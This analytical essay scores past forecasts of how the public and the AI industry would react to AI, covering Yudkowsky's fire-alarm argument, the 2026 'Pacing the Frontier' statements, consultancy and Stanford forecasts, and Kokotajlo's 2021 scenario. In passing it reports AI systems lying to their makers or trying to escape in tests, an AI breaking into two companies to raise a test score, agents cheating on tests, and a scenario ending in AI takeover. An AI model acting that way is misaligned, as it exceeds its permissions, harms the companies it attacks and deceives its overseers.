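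In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, they answer the question *Will there be warning shots?* with "Maybe", which is much softer than "Period". They still advised against waiting. They recalled that in about 2010 people used to say the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models had since done both in laboratory tests, they wrote, and humanity's response had been "a collective shrug".

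Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that a disaster would help much. They argued that any AI that fails clumsily enough to serve as a warning is too weak to be the kind they fear, so companies could blame the accident on the system's stupidity and promise a smarter one. Bostrom's characters reason this way about driverless trucks. Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed out that governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses after covid, even though many experts thought the virus might have escaped from a laboratory.

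Another page on the site, *The Lemoine Effect*, describes how early false alarms can discredit later warnings. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares generalised from his case that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early and others rightly dismiss it. After that, they argued, nobody can raise the alarm again without sounding like the first person, even when the technology has advanced enough to justify it. This claim is more specific than the one in the 2017 essay and easier to check. If it were right, the staff of the AI companies should be the hardest people to frighten, because nobody had seen more false alarms.

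### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had made a similar statement a week earlier.

Something like the incidents in Hobbhahn's story then happened. An AI system broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs on its own initiative, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

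On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

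In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, sponsors of state AI laws used Gwern's disputed term, saying that reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies should be "a warning shot to us all". These legislators had already written bills about AI safety, so they hardly needed to be alerted. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (reproduced in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

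The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

This is hard to reconcile with the social half of Yudkowsky's 2017 argument. He had expected the heads of major AI groups to keep belittling the fear of catastrophe until the end, but by September 2026 several of them were voicing it. It also counts against the Lemoine effect, because the insiders had seen years of minor incidents and became more alarmed anyway. Grace's account fits better. A few people spoke early, and the 2023 statement made it easier for others to do so. A public list of names also lets every employee see which colleagues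 agree, which is about as close as anyone has come to creating common knowledge on this subject.

Speaking up still carried risks, however. On the first day, a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly one in four, were anonymous. They may have feared their employers or online abuse more than looking foolish, but a fire alarm is supposed to make it safe to react openly.

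The wording was also cautious. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the statement and took it as evidence that support was stronger than he had thought. He observed that the drafters had won so many signatures partly by asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, and by not spelling out the full threat. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, quotes Soares as calling the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but far from real candour. The newsletter found that the most common criticism was that the signatories could just stop.

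Outside the companies, people still argued about whether alarm was respectable. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports an exchange in which the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the rhetoric of those who want to stop AI predictably incites violence. Yudkowsky answered that important speech should not be held back because of what a madman might do. Ball was accusing people who raised the alarm of being dangerous, whereas people in the smoke-filled room feared seeming timid. Karpf granted that the risks of a commercial race were real, but he noted that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubted that the industry should police itself.

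### Embarrassment or competition

The companies say competition keeps them from stopping. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who believe they can't safely slow down alone, so they want governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose restraint on everyone. The employees wrote much the same in their statement.

If that explanation is right, a fire alarm would not be enough. In the smoke-filled room, everybody wants to leave as soon as leaving stops being embarrassing, and nobody gains by staying behind, so common knowledge solves the problem. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would all prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. They can all know this, and know that the others know it, and still race, so they need an enforceable agreement to slow down.

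Muehlhauser described nearly this situation in 2014, when he predicted that industry leaders would know AGI was coming and fail to coordinate. His forecast of how elites would behave has held up better than either of Yudkowsky's. The explanation also suits the companies, since it excuses each of them for continuing.

There is also no agreement on what to do, even between people who think the danger is serious and say so under their own names. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

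### Scoring the two claims

| Point | 2014 projection | 2017 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Miss | Silent |
| Speed | Miss | Silent |
| Breadth | Miss | Partial |
| Risk concern | Partial | Partial |
| Persistence | Miss | Silent |

The four misses in the 2014 column come from one mistake. Yudkowsky assumed that people would keep learning about AI through announcements, which seem much alike to someone who only reads about them, but people could try ChatGPT for themselves. His projection is rated partial on risk concern because he correctly expected many people to worry about jobs but wrongly expected that worry to stay at its old level. The projection would be more accurate as a forecast of salience, since even in 2026 hardly any Americans named AI unprompted as a leading problem.

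The 2017 thesis does not address three of the points because Yudkowsky was writing about what would convince researchers and institutions. Its partial ratings come from the passage on panic. He allowed for a general scare without predicting one, and he guessed that it would centre on lesser dangers, as the American public's worries mostly did. His guess that a film would cause it was poor, since the worry of 2023 followed real advances and warnings from leading scientists.

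Yudkowsky's central claim is not one of the five points. Read strictly, it still holds as of December 2026, because no event has made it common knowledge that a particular action is now due. It was also hard to refute, since any incident that leaves some people unconvinced does not count as an alarm. His accompanying forecasts were easier to test, and the one about what the heads of AI companies would be saying was wrong.

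## Reports that expected firms to adopt AI gradually

While Yudkowsky and his critics argued about fire alarms, university panels and consulting firms were publishing more conventional forecasts. Four documents published between 2016 and 2021 expected slow change, but only one of them measured AI's spread by counting companies alone, and the most detailed one expected considerable public fear. This small sample only partly supports the view, common today, that such forecasts expected AI to spread quietly through companies with the public hardly noticing.

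### Stanford's typical city in 2030

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, appoints a new panel of experts every five years. The first panel, with 17 members, described life in a typical North American city in 2030. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". They expected AI to improve step by step, which would make it easier for people to adapt.

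These reports expected gradual adoption because they saw no "general purpose" AI anywhere, and each application took years of specialised research. If every system does only one job, people encounter AI a little at a time, perhaps first in a car and later in a clinic. ChatGPT broke that pattern because people could use it for many jobs through one text box.

The panel did allow for surprises, noting that small improvements in technique, computing power or data can occasionally lead to "novel, game-changing applications". This describes ChatGPT rather well, but the panel didn't say what such an application might be or how quickly the public would respond to it.

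The panel saw AI as something for consumers as well as companies. It called transport and healthcare business sectors, but considered entertainment and home robots more consumer-oriented. Speech recognition was already practical "on our phones and in our kitchens", and children were growing up with assistants on mobile phones. The panel expected robots and entertainment systems to hold limited conversations at first, then increasingly human ones, and to develop something like emotion and empathy.

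It also considered how people would treat such machines. It cited an experiment in which people were more likely to tell a computer when they were born if the computer first told them when it was built. The panel asked whether anyone would still enjoy solitude with apparently social agents "living" in their houses, cars and phones.

The panel was less accurate about which product would matter most. It thought self-driving cars would soon be commonplace and would strongly influence public opinion of AI, because they would be most people's first experience of AI with a physical body. It expected less from home robots. About 16 million Roomba vacuum cleaners had been sold, but few other uses had followed. Stone and colleagues thought robot arms might become useful in the home around 2025, and counted more than half a dozen start-ups making AI-based home robots, mostly for social interaction.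 This forecast was closer to de Garis's household robots than to a web page, but it did not include a panic.

### What the panels wrote about fear

The 2016 panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and dismissed the frightening machines of films and novels as fiction. But it warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and would impede work on making it safe.

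The report predicted that system errors would cause a backlash among users, and that accidents involving self-driving cars would attract more attention than ordinary crashes even if they were rarer. It called people's fear of being marginalised at work understandable, and observed that they notice job losses more than benefits spread thinly across the economy. It said arguments about bias and privacy would probably grow and be hard to resolve quickly, and it called pressure for tougher regulation "probably inevitable". The web version of the policy chapter, AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, leaves out "probably" and adds that "scare-mongering" could feed opposition.

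Jobs and surveillance were among Americans' main worries about AI in 2023, so the panel identified what would worry the public better than most of the storytellers did. Its predictions about generations were less accurate. It expected children to get on better with AI because of early exposure, and younger and older people to see its influence differently. The generations did differ, but by 2026 adults under 30 were heavy users of AI and also more worried about it than people in their fifties.

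The second panel, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) fourteen months before ChatGPT's release. The panel concluded that AI had already made "a major leap from the lab to people's lives". When Brown University (2021) announced the report, it gave choosing a film and helping with medical diagnoses as examples of AI in daily life, and named algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception among the risks.

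Littman also said the report reflected a shift in public conversation from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). Another panel member, Steven Sloman, described AI's reception as mixed. Both were describing 2021, not predicting 2023, but someone who shared their view would not have expected the public to greet a powerful new AI product with enthusiasm alone.

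### How McKinsey counted adoption

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, best fits the view that AI would spread through companies. In September 2018 it published a simulation of AI's effect on the world economy, covering five kinds of technology: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, the automation of routine office processes, and advanced machine learning. On average, about 70% of companies in the simulation adopted at least one of the five by 2030, but fewer than half fully absorbed all of them. The institute estimated that AI could add about $13 trillion to global output by then.

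McKinsey distinguished adoption, when a company starts to use a technology, from absorption, when use has spread throughout the business. It expected both to follow an S-curve. Both start slowly because companies have to pay for new systems and learn how to use them. They speed up as competitors put pressure on the firms that have waited and as supporting skills improve, then slow again when few firms are left to convert.

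The simplest equation for such a curve is dA/dt = rA(1 − A), where A is the share of firms that have adopted and r sets the pace. Growth depends on both the firms that have adopted, which put pressure on others, and those that still could. McKinsey's simulation was more elaborate, but the simple version shows roughly how fast it moves. If 10% of firms had adopted in 2018 and 70% will have done so in 2030, r is about 0.25 a year. The share then rises by about 0.4 percentage points in the first two months, and by only about one point in two months at its fastest.

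An S-curve can rise much faster than that. ChatGPT went from one million users to at least 30 million in about eight weeks, which corresponds to an r of roughly 22 a year, more than 80 times the figure for firms. McKinsey's curve was slow because it described organisations, which have to find money, retrain staff and change how they work, whereas a student can open a free web page without doing any of those things.

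Whether adoption is counted by firm or by worker matters even more than its speed. A hypothetical town has 20 employers and 1,000 workers. If 600 of the workers use a free chatbot at home and no employer has introduced any AI, 60% of workers are users but adoption by firms is zero. If every employer then installs software to detect fraudulent invoices, adoption by firms rises to 100%, though most of the workers may never hear of it.

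The model therefore has no way for a free product to spread from person to person, although companies can influence one another by competing. This omission matters for ChatGPT, which people mostly use outside work.

McKinsey's forecast was based on a model of firms, and companies could take until 2030 to adopt AI even though households took up a chatbot within weeks. The speed of household uptake therefore doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a mistake to read it as a forecast about everybody.

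### PwC's consumers

*Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 study by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, gave consumers a much larger role. It estimated that AI would raise global GDP by 14%, or $15.7 trillion, in 2030. The study attributed more than half of the gains between 2016 and 2030 to higher labour productivity and the rest to consumer demand for products that AI had improved.

Consumers matter even more towards the end of that period. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2018), summarising the study, put the contribution of consumer demand in 2030 at $9.1 trillion, about 58% of that year's total. The two statements are compatible because productivity gains come first and consumer demand overtakes them later, so it accounts for most of the gains in the final year but not over the whole period.

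In its technical report, PwC (2018) expected firms to use AI to tailor products to individual customers, making the products more valuable, and expected AI to save people time on low-value tasks. Both would lead people to consume more. PwC believed that economists had barely explored this side of AI. Wladawsky-Berger described a feedback loop in which better products attract more customers, whose data help the firm improve the products again, so early adopters increase their lead over rivals.

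In PwC's account, firms adopt AI, even when their customers get most of the benefit. Customers buy a car, a film subscription or an insurance policy that AI has improved, and they need not know that AI was involved, whereas ChatGPT's users use AI directly.

GDP also measures free products poorly. The 2016 Stanford panel had made this point about many digital goods and suggested looking at consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. ChatGPT was free for its first two months, so tens of millions of people could start using it with almost no direct effect on GDP, which PwC was forecasting.

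### What Americans thought in 2018

None of these forecasts started from what the public already believed. The best evidence of those beliefs from before ChatGPT is a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford. YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, and they published the results in January 2019. About 82% agreed that robots or AI should be carefully managed. Even an AI enthusiast could agree with that, so the result shows that people wanted caution, not that they were afraid.

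They also asked about more advanced AI. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter that reports the answers, defines the term as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. Asked to suppose that such machines could exist one day, 34% of respondents expected them to be harmful to humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected them to be good, and 18% didn't know. 31% supported developing them, 27% were opposed, and most of the others were neutral.

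Respondents also expected these machines to arrive soon. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, as the survey of AI researchers cited by Yudkowsky had done. The public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

Part of this 35-year gap may come from the definitions, since the researchers had to imagine machines better than all humans at every task. GovAI doubted that this could explain so large a gap, and cited a July 2017 pilot survey in which Americans again gave early dates. But the pilot asked about machines with the intelligence of an average human, also an easier standard than the researchers', so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Better evidence comes from a separate study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh,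 in which the median expert gave even odds by 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave them by 2039.

The early dates are not clearly a sign of foresight either. People who have never thought about a question often put the chance near 50%, and such guessing would produce a median like the 54% given for the first date. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave 50%, close to everyone else's answer. The answers still suggest that many Americans found highly capable AI plausible within a decade, which makes it less surprising that they took warnings about it seriously in 2023.

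### Worry that forecasters could have used

The survey shows that public unease about AI predates ChatGPT. Monmouth University found similar unease in 2015, as did the first wave of the Pew Research Center's series in 2021. People in 2018 had no such chatbot to try, so the survey also supports the earlier conclusion that personal use was not the main source of the fear.

Such evidence was plentiful and easy to find. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public perception of AI in eight countries, cites a European Union survey on digitisation and automation, the World Risk Poll, polling by Brookings and Mozilla, and Zhang and Dafoe's report.

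The three forecasts from 2016 to 2018 came out too early to use Zhang and Dafoe's results. Grace and McCluskey, both writing in 2021, could have used them, but neither started from the number of people who were already uneasy about AI.

A forecaster who combined the survey with the possibility of a popular AI product could have predicted that many people would use the product and still support restrictions. But they could not have predicted from the survey that concern would jump by 14 points, or when. The survey could even have misled them into thinking that, because the public was already worried, concern had little room to grow.

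### Scores and the limits of the sample

| Forecast | Route | Speed | Breadth | Risk concern | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel, 2016 | Partial | Partial | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| PwC, 2017 | Partial | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| McKinsey, 2018 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The 2021 Stanford report has no row because its panel was mainly assessing the state of AI at the time. The 2016 panel is rated partial on route because it expected people to talk to AI at home, but through many specialised products. It is not rated a miss on speed because it mentioned game-changing applications, though a stricter judge could rate it one, since everything else it wrote about pace points to slow change. McKinsey is rated silent on route because counting the firms that adopt AI does not rule out a consumer product.

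All three forecasts describe change over a decade or more, which supports the word "gradually" in the common view. "Through companies" is accurate for McKinsey, half right for PwC, which expected firms to sell improved products to the public, and wrong for the Stanford panel. "Quietly" has the least support. The two consultancies were estimating economic output and had no reason to model the public's mood. The Stanford panel, the only one of the three that tried to predict it, expected fear, backlash and calls for regulation.

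These three forecasts are prominent ones that later writers remember, and they can't represent everything that experts wrote before 2022. Two come from firms whose clients are mostly other firms, which probably explains why those firms measured AI by what it would do for business. Companies that make phone apps or games might have paid far more attention in their forecasts to how fast a product can spread.

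## Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gave each year from 2022 to 2026 its own short history, whereas the Stanford panel and the consultancies described a decade or more at once. Daniel Kokotajlo posted the scenario on LessWrong in August 2021, almost sixteen months before ChatGPT's release. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI.

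Few if any scenarios written before ChatGPT's release came closer to what happened than Kokotajlo's. In it, people talk to chatbots for fun, the hype is "insane" by 2023, and hundreds of millions use chatbots regularly in 2026. He was less accurate about what would worry people.

### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, and then wrote the most plausible 2023 that could follow. He repeated this up to 2026. The probability of the whole story is therefore the product of each year's probability given the years before it. An early mistake can make the later years wrong too, because they continue a history that never took place.

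He chose this method because most stories are written by choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events unfold in order and aren't arranged to entertain anyone or prove a point. Bostrom's and Tegmark's stories both have the weakness he describes, since each plot works only if the public doesn't interfere until the end.

The story came out of a two-day event that Kokotajlo (2021) had announced in June in *Vignettes workshop*. Participants were to write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of each other's work, and revise. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" He admitted that he found some events in his own story implausible but had kept them because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

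One reader suggested that the scenario's year-by-year format may have biased its dates. A writer who has to fill every year may put a new development in each, while someone working in two-year steps might spread the same developments over twice as long. Kokotajlo now thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

### Fun, shallow and popular

In the story's 2022, several large technology companies have further trained their language models to answer questions or hold an engaging conversation. The chatbots are fun but erratic, and not much use for anything important. Intellectuals find them shallow, but people enjoy them enough to pay for them, and the hype is building.

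OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, having made it with the kind of extra training that Kokotajlo described. It was erratic, and LeCun called it "not particularly innovative," as the intellectuals in Kokotajlo's story might have. But the story included no single launch that everyone noticed, and Kokotajlo didn't foresee that the chatbot would be free at first. He also underrated how useful people would find it. Within two months of the release, most Americans polled by Monmouth thought students were very likely to use such products to cheat.

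Kokotajlo later said he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public got, so people were excited by a weaker system than the one he had imagined. He had begun to regret building the story around chatbots, but ChatGPT's reception changed his mind about a month later.

The day after posting the story, Kokotajlo added a note saying he had just learned that China already had a chatbot market worth $420 million a year, with 10 million active users. An article put the world market at about $2 billion and forecast growth of around 30% a year, but Kokotajlo predicted faster growth. At 30%, the market would have reached about $3.4 billion in 2023. By the end of that year, OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of more than $2 billion a year, according to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo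 for the magazine Asterisk.

The note makes the forecast look less bold, because millions of people were already using chatbots when he wrote it. It also shows that he reached the forecast without taking this into account, by asking what companies would do next with their language models.

### The excitement of 2023

In the story's 2023, everyone is talking about whether chatbots have common sense, and some people write "bitter thinkpieces" arguing that they don't. Assistants and companions seem close, and venture capital flows into start-ups whose apps mostly don't work yet.

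Much of this happened, including the thinkpieces. In February 2023, the month Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, *Your Chatbot Isn't Your New Best Friend (And Never Will Be)* (Molloy, 2023) called it irresponsible for news organisations to publish stories pretending that chatbots are sentient.

The public mood in 2023 differed from the one in the scenario, though. Kokotajlo compared the enthusiasm he imagined to the earlier excitement over self-driving cars and drone delivery, which suggests that he expected disappointment to follow. By August 2023, far more American adults were mainly worried about AI than mainly excited. The scenario also doesn't include that year's school bans, open letter or strike.

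In that year, the AI risk community, the researchers and activists who already feared a catastrophe, grows more worried. Almost half of them come to expect some point of no return by 2030, partly because of new arguments and partly because talking to the chatbots is uncanny. Kokotajlo anticipated that talking to chatbots could frighten people who already thought AI was dangerous, but he didn't describe the same fear in anyone else.

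### A lull, then hundreds of millions of users

The hype fades in the story's 2024, when the technology fails to meet the expectations of the previous two years. Most people who like chatbots already use them, so the number of users grows more slowly. A stereotype also develops of a naive "basement-dweller" whose only friend is a chatbot.

In reality ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between November 2023 and the end of 2024. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a review on LessWrong, lists the captured user base among the claims that seemed furthest off. One reader replied that the claim had seemed completely right to them. American surveys slightly support that reader's view. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose by only five percentage points between 2023 and 2024, compared with eleven the following year and ten the year after. Growth in the United States therefore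 looks slower that year, but ChatGPT was far from running out of new users.

In 2021, a reader questioned the predicted stereotype, saying that culture changes more easily over ten years than over one. Kokotajlo replied that stereotypes can form quickly and that this one only had to dampen the hype a little. Molloy's headline suggests that people were making fun of friendship with chatbots by early 2023. If so, the mockery did little to discourage use.

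Kokotajlo's scenario for 2025 centers on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other. AI reaches expert level, and a million gamers flock to a website to play against it. Meta's program Cicero reached roughly that level in late 2022, though only against people who didn't know they were playing a machine, and it did not draw a crowd of gamers. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had also been wrong about the role of games in training, since companies trained their agents on exercises in mathematics, coding and web research.

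By 2026 in the scenario, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for help with small tasks such as choosing what to wear, ordering toothpaste or checking a cover letter. Most also chat for fun now and then, and many treat the chatbot as a friend. The hype returns and the stock market goes wild, but world economic growth doesn't speed up.

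This is a good description of how people came to use ChatGPT, since most of their messages have nothing to do with work. The estimate of hundreds of millions of users was too low, as ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in 2026, but it would have sounded high to most people in 2021.

In the story, users are also fascinated by what chatbots say about themselves, and they ask about the chatbots' feelings millions of times a day. Companies can't keep the answers dull, because users would get bored. The chatbots therefore learn to complain of injustice and express a wish for harmony between humans and AI, and the best excerpts go viral.

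Kokotajlo has changed his mind about this prediction more than once. In October 2023 he reversed it, because a few large companies controlled the best models and could keep them bland. He later wondered whether he had been right the first time, after Anthropic wrote a constitution for its model and Elon Musk's xAI tried to give its chatbot a bolder character. In 2026 he called the prediction partly right and partly wrong. Polls don't show that the public cares about chatbots' feelings nearly as much as about jobs or misinformation.

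### Propaganda, and the danger nobody notices

In the story, the wider public worries about propaganda and censorship. By 2024 political campaigns and governments are training models to persuade people, and a movement against this grows in both American parties. Russia tries to split the movement by setting those who fear censorship against those who fear Russian interference. By 2026 several countries have patchy laws against AI propaganda, and the internet has divided into territories ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

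Kokotajlo predicted the public's fear of AI propaganda better than he predicted the propaganda itself. The surge he expected mostly did not happen, but misinformation and deepfakes were at the top of Americans' worries about AI in 2023. He expected that worry a year later than it came, and he left out the fear of losing work. In his scenario for 2026, some workers do lose their jobs to AI, but people see this as the kind of job loss that has happened many times before.

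One reader, who replied to the post with a list of predictions written in half an hour, came closer on this point. The reader predicted that lawyers and non-technical elites would become alarmed in 2023 as AI took over contract review, and that their alarm would indirectly push governments to regulate. The reader also expected programmers to sour on AI because they feared for their jobs. Screenwriters made the most visible protest, but the reader was right that people would worry about AI taking their work in 2023.

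Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no obvious warning of AI escaping human control, because the systems' mistakes would be clumsy and easy to correct. In his scenario for 2025, researchers discover that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in certain tests. The press covers the finding, but it shocks nobody, because in other tests the same kind of AI will refuse to press the button, or explain that Islam is true. People conclude that you can make an AI say anything.

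Collier thought the 2025 arguments over such experiments had gone much as Kokotajlo described. Kokotajlo meant the example about Islam as a control, because a model's willingness to press the button may mean little if it will also say that. He later tried the example briefly on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. His scene resembles the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares complained of. But it includes nothing like the summer of 2026, when real break-ins by an AI system helped persuade people at the leading companies to ask for a slowdown.

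Kokotajlo meant to continue the scenario past 2026 but never published the rest. He later said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that many readers had approved of the first part without noticing where it was heading. With that ending, the scenario is a story of inattentive humanity in Barnett's sense, because a year before people lose control of the world, they are arguing about propaganda and asking their chatbots how they feel.

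A reader objected at the time that if AI was that important and had that much public attention, any functioning government would be regulating it or threatening to. Kokotajlo had raised the same question in the workshop plan. His answer in the story is that propaganda has left Western politicians too divided to do much. European and American efforts to regulate AI since 2023 have been halting, but they began sooner than the story suggests and covered much more than propaganda.

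### How Kokotajlo scores

| Point | What Kokotajlo expected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Chatbots and assistants that people use at home | Hit |
| Speed | Hype that builds in 2022 and is "insane" in 2023, with no single launch | Partial |
| Breadth | Everyone talking about it, then hundreds of millions of regular users | Hit |
| Risk concern | A movement against AI propaganda, and little alarm about loss of control | Partial |
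| Persistence | Hype that fades in 2024 and returns in 2026, with use still growing | Partial |

The scenario gets partial credit for speed because its yearly entries don't show whether the reaction takes two months or eighteen. Kokotajlo expected interest to sag in a year when it was growing strongly, so persistence is not a clear hit, even though the users in the story never leave.

De Garis has three hits and Kokotajlo two, but hardly anyone would call de Garis's scenario more accurate. Kokotajlo made predictions for each year and was wrong about a lull in 2024, a mistake that a writer who speaks only of the coming decades can't make.

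### The 2025 grading

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* covers much more than the public's reaction. The reviewer scored everything in the entries for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction, giving 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 for right.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partial or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
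| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column differs from the review's totals, which include 8 partial and 6 wrong. With the 19 right, those add up to 33, but the review also gives the total as 35, so the yearly figures are probably correct. On either count, more than half the predictions were right. The share that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

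The reviewer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Multiplying correctness by difficulty gave an average score of 3.37 out of a possible 10. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had scored 2.50 on the same scale, but he made his predictions an average of 36 years ahead. The reviewer considered Kokotajlo's prediction of the size of the largest training run of 2024, at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, among his most impressive.

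These grades are rough, because the reviewer spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick search when unsure. The reviewer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on his next scenario and had not checked every item. Some of the items are also very easy to get right. For example, "The hype is building" counts as a full prediction for 2022, but a grader would probably have marked it correct in any year since.

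After skimming the results, the reviewer had the impression that the specific technical claims had done better than those about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reached the same conclusion on 1 December 2026 after going through the whole story. The scenario was right about the steps from text predictor to chatbot to agent and about the cost of training, but mostly wrong about propaganda, the divided internet and political bubbles. Its 2024 entry mentions the lead-up to "Harris' election", but Donald Trump won that election.

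Two of Kokotajlo's claims about society, "Everyone is talking about it" and "hundreds of millions of people use it", came true, which makes that division a little too simple where the public is concerned. His best predictions were about what ordinary people would do with a chatbot, and his worst were about what political parties, churches and censors would do with the technology behind it. An individual can try a new product in an evening, while an organisation has to decide to use it, pay for it and accept the scandal if its use is discovered.

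### Kokotajlo's own review

Kokotajlo went through the story with Collier in 2026 and was pleased with most of it. He disagreed with the suggestion that people with his views overestimate how fast AI spreads. If anything, he said, he had slightly underestimated it, because he had written "hundreds of millions" and the number of regular users was "already billions". He was right that his estimate was too low, but "billions" is generous. OpenAI reported a little over 900 million weekly users early that year, though other companies' chatbots add to the total.

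He was blunter about propaganda, saying he had "basically missed this", because he thought some of it had happened but far less than he had feared. He had usually explained this by saying that governments, companies and campaigns were slow to adopt the technology, but he was no longer sure. He thought he might have extrapolated from a trend in 2021, when technology companies seemed to him to be openly using moderation to favour the left. That trend faded, and some of the companies then moved towards Trump. The internet didn't divide as he had predicted either, and many people on the left stayed on Twitter after Musk bought it.

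Kokotajlo also allowed that propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone being able to see it, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That could be true, but a prediction deserves little credit if the absence of any visible effect wouldn't count against it, and he didn't ask for credit.

### What one good scenario proves

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, said of the 2021 one in *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right." Alexander took this back in the next sentence and listed several errors, including its predictions about propaganda and the date of American restrictions on chip exports. Still, people read the story today because of praise like this, which came after the outcomes were known.

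Kokotajlo's scenario came out of a workshop meant to produce many, and by October 2021 AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was collecting such scenarios. A LessWrong user wrote a much less well-known one, *A Tentative Timeline of The Near Future*, in 2022. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), the same user gave "probably D" to the first prediction, that a post written by AI with minimal prompting would get 30 votes on LessWrong in 2025. Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction for 2025, with a threshold of 100 votes, and doesn't think it came true. His miss is a minor part of a scenario famous for its success, and few people will ever hear of the other user's miss.

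As an invented example, suppose 50 people write scenarios. One is a skilled forecaster whose scenarios each have a 30% chance of being as accurate as Kokotajlo's, and the other 49 people have a 2% chance each. On average, the skilled forecaster produces 0.3 accurate scenarios and the others produce 0.98 in total, so someone who picks out an accurate scenario afterwards has only about a 23% chance of having found the skilled forecaster. If the chosen writer's next scenario is equally accurate, that chance rises to about 82%, because this time the reader chose the writer in advance.

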